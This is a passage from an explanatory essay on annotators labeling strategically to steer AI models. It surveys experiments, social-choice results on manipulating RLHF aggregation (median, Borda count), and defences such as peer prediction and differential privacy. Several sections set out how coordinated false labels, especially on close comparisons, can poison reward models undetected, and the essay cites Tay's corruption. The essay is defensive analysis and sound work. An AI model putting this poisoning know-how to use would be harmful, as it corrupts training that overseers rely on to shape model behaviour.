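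This is good evidence that the players were not carefully calculating their own gain. But the researchers assume that deliberating means pursuing personal gain, and someone could think hard and decide that an AI shouldn't put up with unfair treatment. The researchers did not ask about motives in the 2024 studies. Kool told the university that the players may have followed a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers: "They could just be taking the easy way out."

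People may also ignore what a requester tells them. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some players choose whether to opt into AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

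The readers chose to read, so they may have been people who would refuse low offers anyway. Still, the result suggests that a single notice has less effect than a reminder on every round. A vendor that sends out impact reports should record who opens them, because otherwise it can't separate the labels of informed annotators from those of uninformed ones.

### Pressing "like" on a song you hate

Treiman got the idea for these experiments from her own social media feed, according to the GovTech article. She deliberately swipes past some videos so the algorithm will show her fewer like them. A recommender system, which chooses what to show each user, learns from such behaviour much as a reward model learns from labels. Its designers usually assume a click shows what the user thinks of the item.

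Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption with their own music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. The player chose songs at random, so only the instructions differed. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half heard that the study was about the general population's tastes. After a warm-up session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about it.

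In the next five minutes, people who had heard about likes used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds.

The gap between 11.7 and 6.4 is weaker evidence of strategy than it looks, because telling people that an algorithm tracks likes comes close to asking them to press the like button. If they were pressing it to get better recommendations, the message should also have had more effect on people who expected to receive recommendations, but the researchers were surprised to find no clear sign of this. To the objection that the message itself prompted the likes, they reply that people in the listening-time group pressed the button less than uninformed people did, although nobody had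 mentioned it to them. A better reply is that expecting recommendations made people more active even when they had been told nothing about how the algorithm worked.

However, the extra likes may not have been false, because Cen and colleagues counted how often people pressed the buttons and did not measure whether the ratings matched their tastes. Evidence of false ratings comes from their survey, in which one person admitted to approving a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Another presses "like" on things they dislike on YouTube, and "dislike" on things they like, so that the algorithm can't "pigeonhole" them. About 47% of the answers described clear attempts to influence an algorithm in everyday life. This figure is unreliable, though, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage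 points.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that most users simply choose the option they like best. It also argues that people would have less reason to manipulate a system that explained its behavior and let them state their preferences directly. The Blink-182 listener, for example, had one button for both "I enjoyed this song" and "play me more like it", and so had to answer one falsely to answer the other truthfully. An annotator with a single box to tick may have the same problem.

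These listeners also wanted to improve their own recommendations, but annotators mostly influence what other people will see. The players who trained an AI for strangers are therefore a closer comparison.

### A lie, or an answer to another question?

An uninformed player in the ultimatum game has to decide "What would I accept?" A player who is training an AI proposer also has to consider "What should the system learn to offer?" The same person can honestly give different answers. In a simple model, she rejects an offer when

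value of refusing an unfair offer + value of improving later offers > money on the table.

Without an AI to train, the second term is zero. If refusing an unfair offer of $2 is worth $1.50 to her, she takes the money. If she then learns that refusing will lead to fairer offers for other people, which is worth another $1 to her, she refuses, because $2.50 is more than $2. Her values haven't changed, but her choice now has an extra consequence.

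Cen and colleagues define a strategic user as one who considers how her behaviour affects what the algorithm does later, so they would count a participant who turns down $2 to influence the AI she is training. But requesters should worry about strategic labeling when people report something other than their sincere judgment, and this participant hasn't reported a judgment. She has made a choice, which may be unwise but can't be false. The ultimatum experiments therefore show that people act differently when they know they are training an AI, but they don't show that people misreport their judgments to it.

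The way people behave when they don't know they are training a model isn't automatically the right thing for it to learn either. In a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article republished by GovTech, Treiman gave the example of people who drive with unusual care because they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that drove perfectly might be more dangerous, so "AI might need to learn to run yellows". The car needs data on how people usually drive to predict what other drivers will do. How it should drive itself is a separate question, and some of the extra care might be worth copying.

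Ruth's labels can also change when she learns how the model will be used. Asked how offensive she finds a chatbot's reply containing a slur, from 0 to 10, she might say 4 because she has read worse all morning. If she then learns that the chatbot will help children with homework, she might say 8. A researcher who treated her first answer as the truth would record a distortion of four points. But the second answer is better for a requester deciding how the chatbot should behave, while the first is better for one who wants to know how offended Ruth was.

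Now suppose Ruth thinks the right score is 6, expects everyone else to say 2, and knows that the requester will average the scores. If she reports 10 to pull the average up, she is labeling strategically, because her answer depends on what she expects other people to report. If she had expected them to say 6, she would have said 6 too. How much this changes the final score depends on the aggregation rule. When she answered 8 about the homework chatbot, she was giving her own view of what was suitable for children, and she would have said 8 whatever she expected the others to say.

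The ultimatum data can't separate these two motives. In the second 2023 experiment, informed players accepted fewer $4 offers. Some may have believed that only an even split is fair. Others may have thought $4 was fair but held out for more.

Players also had to guess how the AI would learn. Suppose it learns how often people accept each offer and then makes the most profitable one. If people accept $2 offers 80% of the time and $4 offers 95% of the time, offering $2 earns it an average of $6.40 (0.80 × $8) and offering $4 earns $5.70 (0.95 × $6), so it offers $2. If acceptance of $2 offers falls to 60%, offering $2 earns only $4.80, and it switches to $4. Refusing unfair offers would then work as the players presumably hoped. But Treiman and colleagues note that the AI could equally have been learning to make fair offers or to leave participants with as little as possible. They expect that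 people would adapt their choices if they knew which of these it was learning to do.

People can also steer a model towards something worse than fairness. As Treiman told the university, "other people might have different agendas". When Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and its account was offline within 16 hours. Those users presumably didn't believe, on reflection, that a chatbot should talk that way.

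### From a bargaining game to an annotation project

Participants in the 2023 experiments worked for about six minutes at roughly $10 an hour, and nobody checked their answers for accuracy. The researchers told some of them that they were training an AI but never showed them what it had learned. Professional annotators face quality checks and could lose future work for changing a label. This would probably discourage them from steering the model, but it might also encourage them to guess the consensus, as with Community Notes.

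It is also unclear how seeing a measured effect would affect annotators' answers. A player in the ultimatum game could easily imagine an AI that learned from her alone. An annotator who reads that her own effect is indistinguishable from chance has less reason to change her answers. But if she reads that her group of 40 made the chatbot noticeably stricter about slurs, she may feel steering it is worthwhile.

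A vendor could investigate whether annotators change their answers to steer a model by varying what they know and what it asks them. Annotators on a real project, with the usual quality checks, would compare pairs of chatbot replies on an eight-point scale. The vendor would tell a third of them nothing about training and another third that their labels train a model. It would tell the final third the same and show them, after each batch, how their group's labels had changed the model. Within each third, half would answer "Which reply do you prefer?" and half "Which reply should the chatbot learn to give?" Each person would have to stay in the same group throughout, because people who change their answers to train a model can keep doing so after the training ends.

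Suppose learning about the training moves people's answers to the first question closer to the answers to the second, which stay the same. Then annotators are mostly answering a different question from the one on the screen, and the vendor could solve that by asking the question it wants answered. To have an 80% chance of detecting this pattern, it would need about 240 people in each of the six groups, if the effect on the first question is as large as the 0.36 in the first ultimatum experiment.

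If the answers to the second question change too, the vendor would need another test to see whether annotators are labeling strategically. It could first ask them to rate each pair privately, promising to keep that rating out of the training data and the quality scores. Then it could show them how others had rated the pair and ask for a second rating, which would be used for both. Annotators who learn from others or worry about their agreement scores would move towards the majority, while those trying to steer the model would move away from it, for example by changing a private 6 to an 8 when others had rated the pair lower.

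## How far can a strategic annotator steer a model, and what limits it?

If some annotators label strategically, the harm they can do depends largely on how the requester combines their labels. In the simplest case, the requester combines them into a single number.

### Five annotators and one setting

Suppose a requester asks five annotators how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the mean of their answers. Their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so if everyone answers truthfully, the mean is 5. Omar, whose ideal is 8, can bring the result closer to it by lying. If he reports 10, the mean rises to 5.4.

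The others can lie too. If the two annotators below 5 report 0 and the two above it report 10, the mean returns to 5, and none of them can do better by changing their own answer. The chatbot is as blunt as it would have been if everyone had been honest, but four of the five labels are now false. If only the two who want a gentler chatbot exaggerate, the setting falls to 3.8, further from what the three honest annotators want.

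The median, or middle value, protects against this. It is also 5, and it stays at 5 when Omar reports 10. With the other four reports fixed at 2, 4, 5 and 6, Omar can move the median only between 4 and 5. He prefers 5, which his honest answer already produces. An aggregation rule is called strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt a classic result to show that every strategyproof rule works like this. The other people's reports fix a set of possible outcomes that the annotator can't enlarge, and the rule picks the annotator's favourite from that set.

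The median is strategyproof only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose Omar thinks that a chatbot that can't be properly frank should at least be kind, so he prefers 4 to 5. He would gain by reporting 4, which moves the median to 4. Most people's preferences about bluntness are probably single-peaked, but preferences about some other choices are not. For example, a person might want a chatbot to either answer a medical question fully or refuse, and think a vague partial answer is worse than both.

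### Lying through comparisons

Annotators mostly choose between answers rather than stating their preferences directly, so the requester has to infer what they care about and how strongly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse what a dishonest annotator can do about this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each annotator values an answer as a sum of its features, weighted by how much that annotator cares about each one, and that the requester wants the behaviour with the highest average value across all annotators. Under the Bradley–Terry model, consistent choices imply strong preferences, so an annotator can exaggerate a preference by choosing in line with it every time.

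Their simplest example has two annotators and two answers. To make it concrete, suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Answer A is fairly accurate and fairly warm, while answer B is more accurate but cold.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the annotator who wants accuracy | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the annotator who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
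| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth, she gets answer B, which is worth 0.75 to her, instead of an answer worth 0.5. This lie succeeds under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method designed to maximise total welfare. It also succeeds under MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect whoever is worst off, if the second annotator's preferences are slightly different.

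In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make the result almost worthless to everyone. Suppose the other annotators want accuracy and nobody cares whether answers rhyme. One answer is accurate, and the other is useless but rhymes throughout and contains a trace of something only the dishonest annotator wants. If that annotator claims to care intensely about rhyme, Pessimistic Social Welfare selects the rhyming answer.

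The example works only because the other annotators have very weak preferences. With k annotators, each of the others cares about accuracy only 1/(k − 1) as strongly as the method allows, so one person with the strongest allowed preference can outweigh them all. With 50,000 annotators, the others would have to be almost indifferent. The proof shows that severe damage is possible, but gives no reason to expect it on a large project.

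### Why no rule is perfect

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best achievable value in the worst case. This loss is at least 80% with five annotators and 99% with a hundred.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. If at least three candidates can win, voters may rank them in any order, and chance plays no part, then the only strategyproof rule is to let one particular voter decide every time.

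We can apply the theorem by treating each candidate as a possible chatbot answer and each voter as an annotator. Each annotator values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and all the others at almost nothing. Whichever answer the training method produces wins the election. If annotators can't gain by lying to the method, voters can't gain by lying in the election, so by the theorem, either one annotator is a dictator or the method never produces more than two different answers.

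Both a dictatorship and a method limited to two answers can choose badly. A dictator's favourite might be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then produces an answer worth about 1 in total when another was worth almost k. A method limited to two answers fails when everybody's first and second choices are outside that pair.

Following the favourite of a randomly chosen annotator can still produce a poor answer for the group, although the method is strategyproof and seems fairer. Suppose five annotators each have a different favourite, which they value at 1, and share a second choice, which they each value at nearly 1. If they consider all other answers worthless, the random pick has a total value of 1, whereas the shared second choice would have had nearly 5.

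The theorem doesn't apply to the median here because single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings. For example, someone whose ideal bluntness is 8 can't prefer 4 to 5. A requester may therefore find a better rule for questions where it knows something about the shape of people's preferences.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose such a rule. It estimates each annotator's weights from their labels, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result within those margins. The most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each annotator, so four times as many labels would halve the limit.

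This guarantee needs strong assumptions. The requester must already know which features matter. Each annotator's comparisons must cover the full range of ways the chatbot could behave. The features must also vary independently, so that a blunt chatbot could have any degree of warmth. If warmer answers are always longer, an annotator who wants more warmth might gain by misreporting their view about length.

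The proof also guarantees little about quality on large projects. Its bound on how far the result can fall short of the best one includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d is the number of features and n is the number of labels each annotator supplies. With 100 annotators and 15 features, each person would have to supply 150,000 labels before that term fell to 1, ignoring constants. People on Anthropic's feedback platforms averaged about 2,700 exchanges in a year. The method may do much better than its guarantee, but a requester would have to test it to find out.

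### What ordinary RLHF rewards

Most requesters pool everyone's labels and train one reward model on them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. If the requester picks the pairs evenly and collects enough labels, the reward model ranks answers exactly by Borda count. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers have therefore adopted a voting rule even when they meant to stay neutral.

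Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival below a candidate they like even less. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 prefer B to A and A to C. The 45 can help B by ranking A last.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 77.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
| 11 of the 45 put A last | 72% | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| All 45 put A last | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |
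| The 55 also put B last | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Eleven people acting together are enough to make B win. When both sides lie, A wins again, but C, which all 100 annotators consider the worst answer, comes second. A single liar would lower A's score by only half a point.

More reassuringly, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained on pooled labels behaves, on average, as if it settled each choice by picking a random annotator and doing what that person would do. If annotators never waver and the model faces the same mix of choices as in training, nobody can gain by lying. An annotator who falsely ranks C above A makes the model more likely to choose B over A, as she wants, but also more likely to choose C over A, which hurts her more than the first change helps.

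The two results differ because they assume different uses of the scores. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the chatbot still gives the lower-scoring answer some of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider the case where training finds the highest-scoring answer, so C never appears and an annotator loses nothing by ranking A below it. Actual training falls in between, which suggests that the harder a requester pushes its model towards the highest scores, the more annotators can gain by misreporting. Annotators who do waver can also cheat more mildly, by choosing A every time when they would honestly choose it six times in ten.

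*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the fitted scores also depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. If the requester leaves out the comparison between A and C, no annotator can lie about it, but the omission itself may change the ranking.

Annotators sometimes have unselfish reasons to label strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which badly hurts the students who need the money and is only slightly better for the majority. A comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much the choice matters to her, so a poorer student might reasonably exaggerate to make up for this.

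Following a random annotator can in theory lose almost all the achievable value, but only if a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. Such cases may be uncommon. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on people's choices about kidney transplants, food donations and trolley problems, and on 2,387 annotators' choices about chatbot answers. The pattern did not arise, so the rule lost only a limited share of the value. Another proposal, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), doesn't rule out lying but limits how much groups can gain by it.

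### Paying for honest answers

A requester could instead give annotators an incentive to be honest, which is easiest when the truth is eventually known. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider drivers who report the probability that a road is congested. Sensors later show whether the road was congested (1) or clear (0), and the platform then decides how much weight to give each driver next time.

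A poorly designed weighting rule would reward exaggeration. Suppose a driver gets full weight for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight for one within 0.5, and no weight otherwise. A driver who is 60% sure and honestly reports 0.6 has a 60% chance of half weight, or 0.3 on average. If he reports 0.8, he has a 60% chance of full weight, or 0.6 on average.

Hao and Duan's rule instead reduces a driver's weight in proportion to the squared error. If he believes that the probability of congestion is p and reports r, his expected penalty is proportional to

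p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

He can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when he reports exactly what he believes. Over time, the most accurate drivers gain the most weight. A median can't do this, because it leaves out an expert whose report isn't in the middle.

However, no sensor will reveal whether a chatbot's reply to a slur was harmful. Hao and Duan also assume that people want weight or money rather than a particular result. Someone who wanted to mislead the platform could gain weight by reporting honestly for a year, then use it for one important lie.

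When there is no correct answer to check against, requesters can use peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs such payments for comparisons. If everyone else is honest, an annotator can expect to earn less by lying. But if everyone reversed all their answers, they would earn just as much, and the payments alone couldn't reveal the reversal.

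Bonuses cause another problem, which Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) address in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose honest work always scores 70, while a trick scores 90 half the time and 40 the other half. Honesty has the higher average, but if the vendor pays a bonus only above 80, only the trick can earn it. Zhang and colleagues look for scoring schemes under which honesty gives the best chance of passing any threshold. They find that no existing scheme naturally offers this without strong assumptions, and they construct one for questions with two possible answers.

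People may not respond to these payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed fee than under peer prediction. The task took little effort, and nobody had told them that honesty could pay, so a vendor might get better results. But payments only make lying more expensive, and an annotator who cares enough about a chatbot's behaviour might accept the loss, just as the ultimatum-game players gave up small sums to make an AI fairer.

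### How many false labels it takes

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how corrupted labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a randomly selected share of them, and trained reward models on the result. The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in a separate set of untouched comparisons. For a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, or about 26,200. For a model with two billion parameters, the margin halved at 32.6%, or about 52,400. If 50,000 annotators had each contributed equally to a dataset, 16.3% of the labels would equal the contributions of about 8,150 people.

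A real manipulator would probably need far fewer false labels. Random errors largely cancel out, but people with a shared aim push the model in the same direction. They can also choose which comparisons to mislabel. When Wu swapped the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were closest in quality, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. False labels on close comparisons are also hard to spot, because honest people disagree about them.

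Most manipulators would want to change one behaviour without ruining the whole model, so they would only need to shift the labels on that subject. If the 40 people who label slurs are split 24 to 16, five people in the majority can reverse the result by switching sides.

The requester may not notice that labels have been swapped. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 50% swapped, using its scores to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

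Filtering annotators can limit manipulation, but it gives the requester a lot of power over the result. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, a change that few individual annotators could cause by lying.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a filter for labels from ordinary users who compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time counts as half-attentive, and one who picks it 50% of the time counts as answering at random. The requester keeps only the attentive users' labels. This should remove careless labels, but it would also remove those of people who sincerely like the weaker model's style. A manipulator could pass the filter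 by answering most comparisons sensibly and lying only on the few that mattered to them.

### Less influence, less to show

The requester could also limit each person's influence directly with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that statisticians use to protect people in databases. Under this guarantee, changing one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more protection. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, explain why this also discourages lying. Whatever a person wants, changing her report can raise her expected utility by at most the same factor, provided utility is never negative. If ε is 0.1, she can gain at most about 10.5%.

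The requester can provide the guarantee by choosing an outcome at random, with probabilities that favour the more popular options. Under a standard formula, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(ε × votes / 2). If 60 annotators prefer answer A, 40 prefer B and ε is 0.1, A wins 73% of the time. If one person switches from A to B, A wins 71% of the time. The drawback is that the requester uses the less popular answer more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 votes split 6,000 to 4,000, however, A is practically certain to win and one vote makes no noticeable difference, so the protection has almost no drawback.

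The guarantee weakens quickly when people collude. Ten annotators acting together can change their expected utility by a factor of up to e^(10ε), which is about 2.7 when ε is 0.1. To limit a group of 40 to a 10.5% increase, the requester would need an ε of 0.0025. If the guarantee covers only one label at a time, it constrains an annotator who supplies 400 labels almost as little as it would constrain 400 colluding people who supply one each.

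Pai and Roth also note the drawback that if no report makes much difference, any strategy, even answering at random, does about as well as honesty. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) likewise notes that differential privacy shrinks the gain from telling the truth as much as the gain from lying.

This creates a dilemma for impact feedback. If a requester guarantees an ε of 0.1 for all of Ruth's labels together, it can tell her before she starts that they will make anything the chatbot does at most about 10.5% more likely, and it will have little to add after training. If her labels could have a large effect, the requester would have something to show her, but she would also have more reason to lie.

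The dilemma is less serious if annotators have some other reason to be honest. Pai and Roth note that honesty can remain clearly the best choice when people care about the report itself as well as its result. A small bonus for careful work or an ordinary dislike of lying could provide such a reason, and even a weak one should be enough when an annotator can gain almost nothing by steering the model. The requester can still tell Ruth what her labels were for and whether it used them.

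### What feedback reveals to a manipulator

A group of annotators can have a measurable effect on a model, so a report on that effect could help people who want to manipulate the model. Suppose a hotel chain secretly pays annotators to prefer answers that recommend its hotels. The annotators want to know which labels work, and the chain wants proof that its payments changed the model. How much they learn depends on the form of the feedback.

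| Feedback | What a manipulator learns | What a vote buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | What worked, in time to try something else | Whether to keep paying |
| Delayed until the project ends | What might work on the next project | Whether to pay a bonus afterwards |
| Individual | The effect of their own labels | Whether this person delivered |
| Pooled | The effect of the whole group | Whether the group delivered, but not who helped |
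| Numeric | Which of two tactics worked better | How much to pay for a given change |
| By example | Which kinds of answers changed | Whether the hotels now appear |

Scores that are both immediate and individual are the most dangerous, because annotators could change one label at a time and keep whatever raised their score. Delaying the scores removes most of the chances to do this. In the six-week contract that Lambert describes as typical, weekly reports would allow five rounds of adjustment, while a single report after the last batch would allow none until the next contract.

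Pooling hides a lone manipulator's effect among everyone else's, but it works badly if the hotel chain has bribed 30 of the 40 people who label travel advice, because the group's effect is then mostly the chain's. The requester could make the chain's effect harder to work out by assigning people to groups at random and reporting a range instead of an exact figure.

Examples are probably the most useful feedback for honest annotators, but they can reveal how the requester checks labels. Suppose a report shows Ruth every label that differed from the policy team's answer. A manipulator who gets the same kind of report learns which comparisons the team checks and can answer similar ones honestly in future. The requester could avoid this by showing only examples it no longer uses for checking.

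It should also show both answers, not only the one Ruth chose. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. On 200 occasions, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the time they did not object. An annotator reading a list of her past choices could easily miss one that somebody had changed.

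The requester can't keep everything from a vote buyer. Once the chatbot is public, the hotel chain can ask it where to stay, and annotators can photograph their screens as they work. Secret ballots limit vote buying in elections because voters can't prove how they voted. But an annotator needs to see the record of a label to dispute it, and she can show a buyer whatever she can see.

This hardly matters for most labels, because a buyer would need thousands of annotators. When only a few dozen people label a subject, the requester might withhold the record until after the model's release. Ruth would then not learn that someone had changed her label until the chatbot was already repeating slurs to users.

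## What could an annotator contest, and who would decide?

Suppose Ruth does see the record and finds the answer that repeats the slur marked "acceptable". She might think that the record is wrong, that someone unfairly overrode her, that the guideline is bad, or that the finished chatbot does things her team's labels never supported. Each complaint needs different evidence and a different person to judge it.

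| Ruth's objection | Evidence she needs | Who could rule | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I marked this harmful, and the file says acceptable." | Her original label, both answers as she saw them, and a log of later changes | Anyone at the vendor who can read the log | Restore the label |
| "They threw out my label, or outvoted me unfairly." | The other votes, the rule for combining them, and the reason for any exclusion | Someone at the requester who had no part in the decision | A recount, a new panel, or a record of the split |
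| "The guideline made us call this acceptable." | The guideline, and answers it gets wrong | Its authors, or a body that represents the people it affects | A new guideline, and new labels for the affected answers |
| "The chatbot does things our labels didn't support." | The chatbot's answers, her team's labels, and a retraining test | The requester's safety staff or an outside auditor | A change to the chatbot, or to what the company says about its raters |

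### The record is wrong

People's memories of their labels are unreliable, so Ruth may be wrong even if she clearly remembers marking the answer harmful. In Wu's experiment on swapped choices, 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After ten of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a reason. On four of those pages, Wu secretly substituted the answer the person had just rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

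Participants left 91% of the 200 swaps unchallenged, even though the page appeared about a second after they chose, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called "morning star". When shown the rival answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

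Nine people who never objected to the swap wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the answers had been switched, so some of those who kept quiet had noticed. Of the 182 explanations that raised no objection, 69 described the answer the person had originally chosen, 42 described the substitute, and 71 were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Ruth might remember better than the participants did, because they were reading unfamiliar text on subjects they may not have cared about. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional tools often keep both on screen. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed more of the swaps, but still only between a third and a half.

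So the vendor should save each label and both answers when the annotator gives the label, and log every later change. Asking annotators to confirm their labels at the end of the week is a poor substitute, because many would confirm a wrong label. The vendor also can't treat Ruth's silence as agreement. A short written reason would also help. More than a third of the unchallenged explanations still fitted the original choice, so a reviewer who compared them with both answers could have caught mistakes the participants missed.

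This is the easiest of the four disputes to settle if there is a log. If Ruth pressed "harmful" and the file changed without explanation, a clerk can restore her label without deciding whether a slur is harmful. The correction will rarely affect the chatbot, since reward models can work well despite many random errors in their training data, but it stops the company from citing her as someone who approved. If the log shows that Ruth changed the label herself during the consensus meeting, the record is accurate and her complaint is about the meeting.

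### The judgment was discarded or outvoted

Ruth could ask the requester to hold a proper vote to replace a meeting in which one person wore down the other. If ten annotators judge the answer separately and six call it acceptable, she has lost fairly, unless the requester counted votes that it shouldn't have.

Ghafouri and colleagues give her some reason to ask. They studied a public dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. The researchers found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing. In one in six cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

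The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their errors didn't cancel out as random errors mostly would. That is why removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. If three of the six annotators who said "acceptable" in Ruth's case were that inconsistent, removing them would turn her 6–4 defeat into a 4–3 win.

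That doesn't prove she should have won. Annotators who rate everything 100 are perfectly consistent, but their ratings are useless. People who give very high ratings also have less room to contradict themselves, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves reward models. A requester could also get the verdict it wanted by choosing its filter after seeing the votes, so it should set the rule beforehand and let annotators see it.

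The requester could next check whether people stand by their labels by showing all ten annotators the same answer again a few weeks later, along with a reworded version, and paying them for the time. It should hide their earlier labels, because Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made. If Ruth says "harmful" both times while three of the people who outvoted her change their minds, the original majority was weak. If she changes her mind too, the requester should record that the case is hard. The test has to include the people who won the vote, because retesting only those who complain would punish them.

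A requester can't skip retesting by guessing which annotators are unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted little or nothing about how consistent an annotator was. They accept that retesting everything would cost too much, but suggest that repeating a small set of items would be informative.

Even when everyone stands by their labels, a majority vote discards those from Ruth's side. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets dissenters' judgments affect the result. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge a new case. A developer then decides how many seats on an imaginary jury go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats at random from annotators who qualify, predicts each juror's judgment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this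 with many juries and reports the median of their averages.

The number of seats each group gets can decide whether the chatbot repeats a slur. Suppose annotators from the group the slur insults would rate the answer 8 out of 10 for harm on average, everyone else would rate it 4, and the chatbot avoids anything rated above 5.5. If the insulted group has three of the twelve seats, the average is 5 and the chatbot repeats the slur. If it has six, the average is 6 and the chatbot avoids the answer. Ruth would therefore want to know who allocated the seats and why. She might also dispute the votes cast from her own seat, since the system would be predicting them for answers she has never read.

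### The instructions forced a bad answer

If the guideline lets the chatbot repeat a slur whenever the user typed it first, "acceptable" is the correct label and no recount will change it. Ruth is objecting to the guideline itself. She needs its exact wording, including the version in force when she did the work, and some examples where following it leads to an answer that few people would defend. A good example would be a child who pastes in a classmate's insult and asks what to do about it.

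The policy team that wrote the guideline is the obvious judge if Ruth has found an oversight. The team may not have thought about children, and would be glad to hear of it. It is a worse judge if Ruth thinks the whole policy is wrong, because it would be judging its own work. Coyne would want evidence from the community about what it finds offensive, and perhaps a representative body if the question is politically contested.

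On Wikipedia, the people who apply a labeling standard can also write it. *Wikibench* (2024) describes a tool that volunteer editors use to build datasets for evaluating AI systems. In a field study, the editors produced labels that recorded where the community agreed, disagreed or was unsure, and they could also shape how the work was done. An editor in Ruth's position could argue about what "harmful" should mean before anyone treated the label as settled.

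A vendor could copy the tool more easily than the conditions that make it work. Wikipedia's editors have long settled disputes among themselves, and they are affected by the AI systems that act on their pages. They aren't paid per label, and nobody can cut off their income for arguing. Paid annotators are usually strangers to one another and often avoid using the product they work on. Open discussion can also make people's judgments less independent, so a vendor that tried it should first collect each person's label privately.

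If the policy team accepts Ruth's point, it also has to deal with the labels made under the old guideline. Suppose her team produced 3,000 of them. Mixing them with new ones would teach the reward model both rules, so the requester would need to relabel the affected answers or leave them out. If the policy team rejects her point, it should tell her why. An explanation such as "historians need the chatbot to quote sources accurately" might persuade her, and if it doesn't, she at least knows what she is being asked to apply.

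### The model does something the labels didn't support

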